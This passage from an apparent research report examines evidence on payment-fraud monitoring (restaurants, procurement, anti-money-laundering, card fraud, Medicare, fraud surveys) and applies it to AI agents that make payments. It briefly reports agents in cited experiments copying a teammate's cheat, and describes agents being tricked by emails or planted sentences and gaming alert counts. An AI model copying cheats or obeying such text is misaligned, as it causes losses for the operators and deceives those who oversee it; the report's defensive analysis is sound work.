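Unflagged theft may explain some of it. NCR designed the detector to avoid false accusations, so it reported only the most blatant cases, and unflagged theft may have fallen much further. Pierce and colleagues give more weight to increased effort by servers. Servers live largely on tips, so those who could no longer steal had a reason to sell more and serve customers better. The average tip rose by 0.3 percentage points from about 14.8% of the bill, which fits this explanation. In the version published in 2015, Pierce and colleagues also consider whether staff found the workplace fairer or felt that managers were watching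 them more generally.

But higher sales per hour account for only part of the gain. Each server's sales rose by at most $2.69 an hour. A typical restaurant had 15 or 16 servers working about 22 hours a week, so this adds roughly $900 a week, less than a third of the increase in revenue. Much of the rest probably came from longer hours, since servers with no flagged theft before the installation worked about 2.25 hours more per week afterwards. It is unclear whether the software caused the increase in hours.

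At the same time, the restaurants adopted a second product that ranked servers by productivity. It didn't rank bartenders, but they improved by similar amounts, so the rankings are probably not the main explanation. The revenue gain is still much weaker evidence about theft than the 22% fall.

Deterrence seems to explain most of that fall too. The same employees stole less after the installation, and managers rarely fired anyone. Many managers instead told staff about the software or let the news leak. Servers previously flagged for theft became more likely to leave, but not especially in the two weeks after an alert, which suggests they quit because stealing had become harder. Some servers may have switched to thefts the software couldn't detect, such as taking food home, in which case the real improvement was smaller than 22%.

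An operator shouldn't expect a similar revenue gain from monitoring an agent, which has no tips to earn in place of stolen money. The alerts could still be useful, but only if somebody acts on them. Telling restaurant staff about the software was often enough, but an operator may have to block an agent's payment, correct its instructions or withdraw its permissions. The operator can also run a new detector over old records, as NCR did, to find out how common a problem was before anyone tried to fix it.

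Monitoring may also stop misconduct from spreading. In *Peer Influence in Worker Misconduct*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that workers pick up misconduct from co-workers but strategically limit it when there is enough monitoring. Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments lacked this caution and copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

### The cost of approval before payment in Pakistan

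In Punjab, Pakistan, a monitor has to approve most government purchases before the supplier gets paid. A procurement officer chooses the supplier, receives the goods and sends the paperwork to the monitor, the district's Accountant General, who can release the payment or demand more documents. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested what happens when the monitor has less power.

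The researchers randomly divided about 600 officers into four groups. The first group got more autonomy. These officers could spend $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and for other purchases the monitor could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Officers in the second group could earn a bonus of between half a month's and two months' salary for getting good value. The third group got both and the fourth neither. The researchers compared prices across 21,183 purchases of 25 ordinary goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, adjusting for the exact type of product.

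Autonomy reduced prices by about 9% without reducing quality. Bonuses alone reduced them by about 3%, which was not statistically significant. Autonomy didn't increase the number of extremely high prices, so there do not seem to be a few large frauds behind the average saving.

The results depended on the monitor. Bandiera and colleagues used the share of purchases approved in the last month of the financial year as a sign of how much a monitor held up paperwork. Where this share was below 22%, autonomy made no difference to prices, but with the worst monitors it cut them by up to 20%. Bonuses, by contrast, reduced prices by about 6% under prompt monitors and had no effect where the share was above 48%. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and chose the two thresholds after seeing the data, so it is less reliable than the average effects.

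Suppliers charge more when they expect to be paid late, but delays alone could explain the savings only if suppliers' annual interest rate were 242%. Officers with more autonomy also spent more time on procurement, and they cared less about whether a supplier could help them get approvals.

A simple model in the paper shows when an approval step is worth having. These are the prices the researchers assumed for one illustration, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier would accept:

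| | No monitor | Good monitor | Corrupt or slow monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Corrupt or careless officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

If half of the officers are good, the average price without a monitor is 111.5. Adding monitors lowers the price to 106.5 if all of them are good, but raises it to 121.5 if only half are. An approval step therefore saves 5 when every monitor is good and adds 10 when the monitors are no better than the officers.

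The experiment can't separate deterrence from detection, because it measured prices, not theft. The 9% is the costs that the approval step had imposed minus any losses it had prevented. The experiment also doesn't show that officers can do without monitoring, because all purchases, including those made with the cash, remained subject to an audit after the end of the year.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the study, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. That would be bad advice for an agent whose payments are irreversible. The experiment also doesn't show that automated checks would do the same harm. Much of the harm in Punjab came from monitors who had the power to delay, but a program that compares a payee with an approved list returns a result immediately and can't take a bribe.

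The cost could return when the program refers a payment to a person. If staff take a month to clear invoices the monitor has held, honest suppliers will eventually raise their prices to cover the wait, and the company's fraud statistics won't show the increase. Operators should therefore record how long payments are held and whether slow approval goes with higher prices. A fixed list of the documents a reviewer may demand, as in Punjab, would also help.

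### Checklists that discouraged auctions in Chile

Audits after payment can also distort spending, even when the auditors are honest. In 2011 and 2012, Chile's national comptroller gave public bodies a score based on their size, and those above certain cutoffs were more likely to face an audit. The scores and cutoffs were secret, so bodies just above a cutoff should otherwise have been similar to those just below it. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) compared these two groups in *Distortion by Audit* to estimate how an audit changed a body's later purchases.

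Audited bodies bought less through open auctions and more through direct contracts, in which officials choose the supplier themselves, usually after a single quote. This surprised the comptroller's leadership, because the government had been promoting auctions. Officials justified more than half of the shift as "emergency" purchases, the reason considered most open to abuse. Fewer suppliers competed, and more of the contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices also appear to have risen, although the researchers could compare them for only some products.

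The likely cause was the auditors' checklist, which contained 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and between four and seven for direct contracts. If an honest official has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each checkable step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 66% with 53 steps and 10% with five. Real auditors don't apply every check, so the comptroller conducted additional audits of 105 contracts to measure the actual difference. Auctions still received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many recorded infractions.

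Officials had reason to care about infractions even though formal penalties were rare. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% considered the overall consequences of an infraction, including damage to their careers and reputations, at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. Only 27% of the officers contacted responded, and they may have been those with the strongest views.

The change came entirely from officials reacting to the audits, which deterred them from using auctions. The audits examined contracts from earlier years, while Gerardino and colleagues measured new purchases, which the auditors had not yet seen and so could not have corrected. The estimate applies only to medium-risk bodies near the cutoffs, and audits have had better effects elsewhere. For example, Gerardino and colleagues cite a study by Zamboni and Litschig in which a higher audit risk reduced corruption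 in public procurement.

An agent that never learns the results of an audit can't react in this way. But a developer might retrain it on those results, or an operator might instruct it to minimize alerts. Suppose a company applies ten checks to each purchase order and two to each card payment, and judges its agents by their number of alerts. An agent could then improve its record by paying for everything by card, or an employee who configures the agent could set it to do so.

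Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies that would also suit a company whose agents make payments. Auditors could check a random selection of steps in the longer procedure, so that both procedures receive the same number of checks. They could look more closely at the reasons given for using the shorter procedure, or audit its heaviest users more often. The company in the example could start by comparing alerts per check instead of alerts per purchase, and looking for any sudden move to card payments after an audit.

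## What deployed monitoring systems catch and how many false alarms they raise

Companies, banks and governments have run automated monitors on real payments for decades, but they seldom know how much fraud those monitors miss. They usually count alerts, reports and money saved, which gives some idea of where monitoring has paid for itself and where it has produced more alerts than anyone could review properly.

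### Continuous monitoring inside companies

In 2005, auditing the SAP system at one Siemens site, which handled purchasing, payments and accounts, took almost 70 person-days. The auditors could cover each site only once every two years, too seldom to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law on companies' financial reporting. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a pilot of automated checks in the company's American IT audit department. The checking system ran separately from SAP and could only read its data, so it was harder to tamper with than an audit module inside SAP. Such checks can confirm every day, for example, that the three-way match is switched on or that no employee can both create a supplier and pay it.

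The team first estimated that it could automate 25% of the audit work, but the figure turned out to be 68%. By another count from the pilot, about 75% of the controls were suitable for automation, half with little or no change and a further quarter after redesign. Alles and colleagues conclude that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgement can be written as formal rules.

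Both figures measure the auditors' work, not the fraud the checks would catch. A program that performs 68% of the steps could catch far less than 68% of the fraud if the remaining steps include the difficult ones, such as asking a manager why a supplier won a contract.

Daily checks also produce far more alarms than an audit every two years. If nobody fixes a wrong setting for a month, a daily check can raise 30 alarms about it. Alles and colleagues identify preventing such "alarm floods" as a critical task. Their solution arranges alarms in a hierarchy and sends each one to the person whose role it concerns. If somebody switches off the three-way match at one site and 200 invoices go through unmatched, a simple system might raise 201 alarms. A hierarchical system can raise a single alarm about the setting and list the invoices under it.

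This makes the alarms manageable, but someone still has to check the 200 invoices, because somebody may have switched off the match to get one of them through. Sending alarms by role can also fail when the person responsible for a setting is the one who misused it. For the same reason, an alarm about an AI agent shouldn't go only to an inbox that the agent manages.

Other companies were slow to follow. Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012), in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, cite surveys of accounting firms' clients from 2006 to 2011. Only 5% to 15% of the clients had a fully operational continuous auditing system, and another 15% to 35% had a partial one.

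The electricity company AEP achieved little with its automated testing programme for about three years, in large part because it struggled to work out how to begin, according to the trade magazine CFO. It eventually used the automated tests for low-risk areas, which freed its eight auditors to examine new risks such as data privacy. Its audit manager cited accounts payable as an example of a routine audit that had been designed years earlier and was unlikely to reveal much new. That reasoning would no longer apply if AEP replaced its accounts-payable clerks with AI agents, because the old tests would then cover a new risk.

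CFO reported that internal auditors at the drug company Talecris kept control of the monitoring program so that nobody could change the tests' parameters without their knowledge. COSO gives similar advice on changing an AI system's thresholds.

### Where the 90% figure for money-laundering alerts comes from

Banks use similar software to look for money laundering, which means moving criminal money in ways that hide where it came from. An analyst reviews each alert and, if the activity looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities.

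It is often said that more than 90% of these alerts are false. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the software vendor DataVisor, cites the consultancy PwC for a range of 90% to 95%. ACAMS's *The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring* (2010), a survey by a professional association for anti-money-laundering staff, similarly found that fewer than 10% of alerts typically led to an investigation. However, institutions reported this figure themselves, and an investigation may still end without a SAR.

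In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, published counts from 19 institutions. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from a single alert, 96% of the alerts did not lead to a report. The true share could be lower, because one SAR can cover several alerts, or higher, because some SARs start with a tip from a branch employee. The institute wanted lighter regulation, so it had a reason to publish numbers that make the system look wasteful, but the ratio is consistent with the other estimates.

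The share of alerts that lead to SARs also seems hard to raise. EY (2018), another consultancy, interviewed banks in late 2017 and found that this share was no higher than in 2014, even though the banks had kept investing heavily in their controls.

The other 96% may not all have been false. PwC (2019) describes the standard process, in which an analyst who considers an alert not suspicious closes it and the bank counts it as a false positive. Some of these closed alerts may concern real laundering. A SAR likewise records only a suspicion, and some of the people named in SARs are innocent. A bank may never learn whether a customer's money was criminal, whereas a company can usually find out whether it paid an invoice twice.

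The 90% figure is the share of alerts that are false, not the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate payments that are flagged. A bank that raises 960 false alerts on a million legitimate payments has a false positive rate below 0.1%, even if 96% of its alerts are false.

Protiviti (2023), a consultancy that helps banks adjust these systems, argues that the ratio of alerts to suspicious activity reports is not enough to judge a monitor. It recommends also considering how many known warning signs the system covers and how rarely auditors and regulators criticize it. Neither addition measures recall, the share of illicit activity that the system catches. Coverage is still sensible to include, but the lack of criticism is a weaker measure because a regulator can be satisfied with a system that catches very little.

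### What happens to the reports

Banks and law enforcement give different accounts of how useful SARs are. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure may understate how often SARs are used, because investigators can search the SAR database without telling the bank. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that more than 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those reports include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as SARs.

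The two figures are compatible, because many investigators may use the database even if most of the SARs in it are never useful. Neither figure measures how much laundering the reports prevented.

Filing a SAR does not necessarily stop the payment. Journalists obtained more than 2,000 SARs, covering transactions worth over $2 trillion, in the leak known as the FinCEN Files. According to PYMNTS, the files showed that several of the largest banks had moved money for people and firms involved in crime. A bank can therefore detect suspicious activity, report it and still carry out the payments, though the leaked SARs were too small a selection to show how often this happens. Similarly, an operator that only records alerts about its agents would not stop the suspicious payments.

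### Card fraud and late labels

Card issuers learn more about their mistakes than banks that look for money laundering do, because cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. Such payments are rare. In a widely used public dataset of European card payments from September 2013, released by the payments company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles, 492 of 284,807 payments (0.17%) were fraudulent.

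Fraud is so rare in this dataset that a detector that never flags anything would be right 99.8% of the time, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure. The false positive rate matters far more. Even with a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, only about 12% of a detector's alerts would be correct.

Labels, which record whether a payment was fraudulent, arrive at different speeds. When the issuer flags a payment, it can contact the cardholder and may have an answer the same day. But it learns of a fraud it missed only if the cardholder notices and disputes the payment, and card networks typically allow about 120 days for that. In June, the issuer therefore knows most of what happened in January but much less about May.

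This delay can distort a model trained on past payments. If the issuer treats every undisputed payment from May as honest, the model will learn to treat the newest frauds as normal. Leaving out May would give the model no examples of the newest methods. One compromise is to train one model on older payments, whose labels have mostly settled, and another on recent alerts that staff have investigated, then combine their scores.

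Disputes aren't perfect labels. Some cardholders miss small frauds, and others deny purchases they really made.

### How much machine learning has reduced false alarms

In a 2018 paper, Roy Wedge and colleagues from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA tested a machine-learning model on about 1.85 million stored card transactions. The model used automatically generated summaries of each card's past behaviour, such as how much its spending usually varied. It raised about 133,000 false alarms, 54% fewer than the roughly 289,000 from the bank's existing system, while missing a similar number of frauds.

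The false positive rates were still roughly 7% and 16%. No bank could question that share of its ordinary card payments, so the test data probably contained unusually many difficult or fraudulent ones. The relative improvement is therefore more informative than either rate. However, that improvement was measured on past data, which can't show how fraudsters would have responded to the new model.

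The improvement came largely from using cardholders' purchase history. An issuer that has watched a card for two years can compare a purchase with hundreds of earlier ones by the same person, but a new agent has no such history.

A vendor that advertises a 54% reduction in false alarms should also report recall and the false positive rate before and after the change, since any monitor can halve its false alarms by flagging fewer transactions and missing more fraud. Ogunsusi reports both measures for agent payments, but only on synthetic transactions.

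### Medicare's claimed savings

Some government payment programmes must let outsiders check their results. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors, clinics and other providers for each service they bill. Since June 2011 its Fraud Prevention System has searched these bills for suspicious patterns. The system sends leads to contractors, who investigate them by analysing data, interviewing people and visiting premises. The contractors can then have payments suspended, bills rejected, overpayments recovered or a provider expelled from the programme.

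Congress required the health department's inspector general to check the system's savings in each of its first three reporting years. In the first year, HHS OIG's *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies* found that the department had left out some of the required amounts and that its data were inconsistent. For the next two years, the auditors certified both "identified" savings, which are everything the system found, and "adjusted" savings, which are the part that Medicare could reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying.

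| Year | Identified savings | Adjusted savings | Adjusted savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to September 2013 | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $1.34 |
| January to December 2014 | $454.0 million | $133.2 million | $2.84 |

For the earlier of these years, *Fraud Prevention System*, by the agency that runs Medicare (CMS), reported a return of $5 for every dollar spent. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* certified a return of $1.34. Most of the gap arises because the CMS figure included money that Medicare had identified but would probably never recover.

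CMS did not fully accept the lower measure and told the auditors it would keep basing expansion decisions mainly on identified savings, partly because recovering money depends on many other processes. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) replies that identified savings don't represent a true return. CMS has a point about using identified savings to compare detection models, since a model that flags a dishonest clinic is no worse if the clinic goes bankrupt before repaying. But the auditors are right about how to judge whether the whole system is worth its cost. A company that buys a monitor for its agents should also ask how much money was recovered or never paid out.

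The adjusted figure still depends on how much credit the system gets for investigations it did not start. In 2014, investigations started by the system accounted for $85.8 million of the savings. The other $47.4 million came from existing investigations to which the system contributed a lead. HHS OIG notes that it is generally not feasible to determine how much each source contributed, because contractors also use complaints and their own analysis. If the system got no credit for the existing investigations, its return would fall from $2.84 to about $1.83 per dollar. The savings would still exceed the cost, but some of the investigations the system started might have begun later without it.

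These figures make Medicare's system one of the better-documented successes in payment monitoring, but they don't include its false alarm rate. The return also doesn't account for the trouble caused to honest providers.

The US Treasury's figures are more recent but apparently haven't been certified in a comparable way. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) reports that the Treasury screened $3.7 trillion in federal payments and stopped $175 million in improper ones by verifying recipients before paying them. That is about $47 for every million dollars screened. The low share could mean that improper payments are rare or that the screening misses most of them, and we can't tell which from these two totals. The screening may still be worthwhile, because checking a recipient against a list costs so little.

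### What false alarms do to reviewers and honest payers

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms have reason to expect the next one to be false. Osterrieder (2025) describes this problem in teaching slides on money laundering, where an analyst may have 30 to 60 minutes for each alert and hundreds of alerts waiting. At 45 minutes each, 200 alerts take 150 hours, or about four weeks of work for one person. The pressure to clear the backlog encourages analysts to close alerts without a real investigation, and some genuine cases get closed too.

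The slides describe a mechanism but give no data on how often analysts do this. A company can measure it among its own reviewers by planting frauds in the queue and having a second person review a random sample of closed alerts. If reviewers spend much less time on each alert and miss more of the planted frauds as the queue grows, the queue is too long.

Reducing alerts can be difficult for a bank even when everyone agrees there are too many. Osterrieder says that banks need regulators' approval to do it, and that regulators worry more about missed crimes than false alarms. A company monitoring its own agents usually has more freedom, but the manager who sets the threshold may also worry more about missed fraud, because it is more embarrassing than overworking reviewers.

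False alarms also hurt the people being paid. When Medicare suspends payments to a provider, it holds the money in escrow until the suspension ends, then deducts any overpayments and hands over the rest. An honest clinic eventually gets all of its money, but it has to pay its staff without it in the meantime.

An AI agent can't phone the bank to explain a false alarm, and its task may need many payments. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of purchases and a task needs 50 of them, about 39% of tasks will hit at least one block, assuming the errors are independent. The agent may then retry, switch to a more expensive seller or abandon the task. Each retry can trigger another alert, so one mistake by the monitor may look like a pattern of misconduct by the agent. The monitor should therefore return a clear status, such as "held for review", and the agent's software should block retries of a held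 payment.

### Ranking, grouping and feedback

The simplest way to help reviewers is to rank alerts by expected value, which is the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount at stake. An alert with a 2% chance of exposing a £20,000 fraud has an expected value of £400, while one with a 40% chance of exposing a £100 fraud has an expected value of £40. Ranking by probability alone would put the second alert first. Reviewers should also check some alerts at random, because if they never reach the bottom of the list, a fraudster can avoid detection by keeping every payment small.

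Grouping alerts reduces repeated work. Forty alerts about one supplier can become a single case, so the reviewer needs to look up the supplier's contract only once. For agents, grouping alerts by both agent and seller makes sense, because a faulty agent can trigger alerts at many sellers and a dishonest seller can trigger them for many agents. But a reviewer who finds an innocent explanation for the first few alerts may close the whole group without checking the rest.

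Feeding review results back into the monitor should make later alerts more accurate, but this happens less than one might expect, even in a well-funded programme. In a later audit of the Medicare system, HHS OIG found that CMS was not evaluating its models by the amounts it actually expected to prevent or recover, and concluded that the system was less effective than it could be. OIG recommended that CMS make better use of performance results to refine the models.

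Feedback from analysts can also train a monitor badly. If analysts close 96% of alerts, a model that recommends closing every alert will agree with them 96% of the time. A model trained on hurried decisions will repeat the mistakes in them, and its high agreement with the analysts will make it look successful. A monitor also gets no feedback on payments it never flagged. The company should therefore train it on confirmed outcomes, such as a refund or a supplier's admission, and include a random sample of unflagged payments that somebody has reviewed carefully.

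Protiviti says that systematically adjusting banks' monitoring systems reduces false positives. This is plausible, but Protiviti sells that service. EY found that conversion into SARs had not improved in about three years, which suggests that the usual adjustments have achieved less than banks hoped.

### What agent payments lack

Card issuers and Medicare have years of payments confirmed as honest or fraudulent, while a company with new agents has hardly any and may not get more just by waiting. Cardholders read their statements and dispute what they don't recognise, but few people will read through thousands of tiny purchases. An undisputed agent payment is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than an undisputed card payment. The company has to create many of its own labelled examples by comparing receipts with price lists, matching request fingerprints and planting improper payments.

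Card issuers can also compare each cardholder with millions of others, most of whom change their habits gradually and independently. The best-documented production traffic on x402 came from only six agents. Adding agents would help less than adding cardholders if many of the agents used the same model, because one update could change all their spending at once. A monitor that compares each agent with the others would then detect nothing unusual.

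Finally, the successful systems can often act after an alert. A card issuer can reverse a payment, and Medicare can deduct an overpayment from what it owes the provider next month. By contrast, a seller on x402 can keep the money and never use that payment address again. An accounts-payable agent is in a better position if it pays the company's regular suppliers, because the company has years of their invoices, including known duplicates and errors, and can deduct an overpayment from the next bill.

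## Fraud case records, surveys and reported agent losses

Unlike alert counts, case records can show how a fraud came to light when no monitor flagged it, because they start from a known fraud and work back to whoever noticed it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected such cases since the 1990s. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, with a median loss of $104,000 and a median duration of 12 months.

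In occupational fraud, people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. An AI agent has no use for the money, so a person committed the fraud in every case in the collection. The investigations also took place between January 2024 and September 2025, when few companies let agents make payments. The cases can still show which sources of information a company would lose if it replaced its clerks with agents.

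### How employee fraud comes to light

Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common source:

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Examination of documents | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
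| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Notification by police | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

Automated monitoring first detected only 3% of the frauds, although 49% of the organisations had proactive data monitoring at the time. Even if all of those detections were at these organisations, monitoring first detected only about 6% of their frauds.

These figures probably understate what monitoring achieves. An auditor who finds fraud by following up a suspicious pattern in the data may record it as detected by internal audit. ACFE also asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and a fraud that monitoring stops in its first week is unlikely to be that case. Even so, when a company automates its payments, automated monitoring may not make up for the loss of the people who currently notice most fraud.

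### Who would report an agent

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds in the 2026 collection. Tips from outside the organisation, about a third of all tips, exposed roughly 15%. Each source's share of tips was almost the same in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

Much of what employees notice about a fraudulent colleague has no equivalent in an AI agent. In 84% of ACFE's cases, the fraudster showed at least one of 20 warning signs. The most common were living beyond their means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a vendor or customer (17%). These figures don't show how well the signs identify fraudsters, because ACFE has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also have money problems. Examiners also described the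 fraudsters after learning what they had done, which makes ordinary behaviour look suspicious. Still, a clerk's unexplained new car may lead a colleague to ask questions, whereas an agent that misdirects money has no personal spending to notice.

Tips from colleagues could still expose fraud by the people who write an agent's instructions and maintain its tools. But a department with three employees and 20 agents has fewer potential witnesses than one with 23 employees, and those three may never look at an individual payment.

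Tips from outsiders are more likely to continue, especially if the outsider loses money too. Suppose a fraudster's email persuades an agent to send the £800 for machine parts to the wrong account. The real supplier will ask for its money when the invoice falls due, perhaps 30 days later. That is too late to recover the £800, but it may stop the next payment from going to the wrong account. A supplier that has gained from a double payment or an overcharge has no such reason to report it, though a competitor that lost the sale might. Competitors supplied 2% of the tips.

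Outside tips will probably be rare when agents make purchases for a fraction of a cent. The seller may know the buyer only as a payment address, and nobody will investigate a missing $0.007, so the operator has to find its own errors.

An operator can tell agents to report each other. But in Vaid's experiments, when agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, most of them copied it, and nobody has shown that an instruction to report misconduct would reliably reverse this. A company could use agents' reports as an extra source of leads, but it shouldn't count on them to replace 24% of its detections.

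Training the remaining staff to report suspicious payments is cheap, but the evidence for it is weaker than ACFE's report suggests. Trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, assuming that organisations with and without training had similar numbers of staff. ACFE reports that they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so about 67% of the whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

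Among tips that arrived through a formal channel, 46% came through a web form, 34% by email and 23% by telephone (some used more than one). Most of these tips are text, which a company might let an agent sort, so employees need a channel that the agent can't filter as much as suppliers do.

### Organisations with controls lose less

ACFE compares the losses of organisations that had a given control with the losses of those that didn't. These are six of its 18 comparisons:

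| Control | Organisations with it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
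| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 and 12 months |

ACFE says that controls are associated with lower losses, which does not establish that data monitoring halves the cost of fraud. Elsewhere, however, it lists monitoring, management review and surprise audits as the "most effective" controls, which suggests that they cause the reduction.

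The figures for codes of conduct are a good reason to doubt that each control causes the whole reduction in losses associated with it. Organisations with a code lost half as much as those without one, the same reduction as for surprise audits. But a document that most employees sign once and forget probably doesn't deter as much theft as an unannounced visit from an auditor. The 12% of organisations without a code probably also lack many other controls. Employee support programmes, which offer counselling for problems like addiction and debt, are associated with 36% lower losses. They may help somewhat, but part of that gap surely comes from other controls at the organisations that can afford them.

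Organisations that have one control tend to have others. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 58% had data monitoring and 52% had surprise audits, compared with 17% and 16% of smaller ones. Each comparison covers a single control and does not adjust for the other 17. Organisation size is probably not the main explanation, because the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones. Many other differences, such as how competent the managers are, could still be part of the explanation.

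Monitoring could also produce a gap in median losses without preventing any loss. Suppose ten companies with monitoring and ten without it each suffer one fraud. In each group, five frauds cost $50,000 and five cost $150,000. The companies with monitoring discover all ten, so their median loss is $100,000. The others discover only the five large ones, so their median is $150,000. The monitored companies appear to lose a third less, but both groups lost the same amount. The collection contains only discovered frauds, so this effect may account for some of the difference.

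Asking examiners for their largest case may have the opposite effect. Of the examiners, 29% had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years, while 41% had investigated five or fewer. The largest of 20 frauds will usually be bigger than the largest of five. If good monitoring gives an examiner more cases to choose from, the company's reported losses will look worse.

The field experiments are better evidence of what monitoring causes. For example, theft-detection software reduced flagged theft in restaurants by 22%, a substantial effect but much smaller than the 53% gap in ACFE's table. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 53% is spurious. An operator should use the table as a list of controls worth testing on its own agents and ignore the percentages.

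### Overriding controls and working together

Examiners named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. The most common was a lack of internal controls (33%), followed by the override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%).

A manager can override a control by, for example, telling a clerk to pay an invoice now and find the purchase order later. The clerk may object, but doing so usually puts their career at risk. A conventional program that enforces a payment limit would block a payment over the limit even if a chief executive ordered it, so the weak point becomes whoever can change the limit. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but they caused a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the median for ordinary employees. The few people who can change every agent's limits may be able to cause similarly large losses, whatever their job title.

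Someone with no authority can also trick a language model that reads email into an override. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes a payment request that Rumbi Petrozzello, a board member of an investment firm, received from someone posing as its chief executive. The message included a long exchange between the chief executive and the finance chief, with accurate details about the firm, and Petrozzello found it very convincing. An agent would be even less likely to detect the fraud, because it has never dealt with either executive in person. The payment program should therefore accept approvals only from the system that issues them, never from email text.

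Losses were much larger when people colluded. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. At least two people took part in 49% of cases. These figures seem to support segregation of duties.

The median fraud lasted 12 months in all three groups, which doesn't support the usual explanation that accomplices help hide the fraud. Larger groups took money faster, at about $27,000 a month for three or more people compared with $4,600 for one. Accomplices may have helped by approving larger payments. Ambitious schemes may also need more people, or executives, who steal more anyway, may find it easier to recruit accomplices. These figures can't be used to determine what would have happened if one of three participants had refused.

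Agents could weaken the link between the number of culprits and the size of the loss. A clerk who wants to pay a fake supplier may need a colleague to approve the payment, but an employee who writes the instructions for both the paying agent and the approving agent can act alone. So can a supplier that discovers a sentence that gets past both agents. Either would count as a single perpetrator but could take as much as a group, so a company that plans its controls around the $55,000 figure for lone fraudsters would underestimate its possible losses.

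Forging documents alone has also become easier. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and false electronic documents in 28%. Journal of Accountancy reports that free websites now generate custom receipts and that an AI image editor can make them look worn. Fraudsters also invent suppliers, with tax forms, a website and a phone line answered by a scripted voice agent. An invoice agent that searches the web to confirm a supplier exists could find all of this and approve the payment. The warehouse's record of deliveries is much harder for an outsider to fake.

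### Frauds that nobody finds

The examiners in ACFE's survey estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. This is a professional opinion, not a measurement, since most respondents know only about frauds that reached them.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales measured undetected fraud at large American public companies. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, which forced its clients to find new auditors. The new auditors, regulators and journalists examined these companies unusually closely, so existing frauds were more likely to be discovered there than at other companies.

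Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, d the chance that a fraud is detected in normal times, and s the chance that it is detected under close scrutiny. The share of companies caught is F × d among ordinary companies and F × s among former Andersen clients. Dividing the first by the second cancels F and leaves d/s. Since s can't exceed 1, d can't exceed this ratio. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a ratio of about one third, so at least two thirds of frauds normally go undetected. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

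The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, some of the extra fraud exposed among them reflects more fraud committed, and the share that goes undetected is smaller than estimated. The paper argues that the clients were similar to other companies before Andersen's collapse. The estimate also covers companies that deceive investors, not clerks who steal from companies, and it provides no direct evidence about agents' payments.

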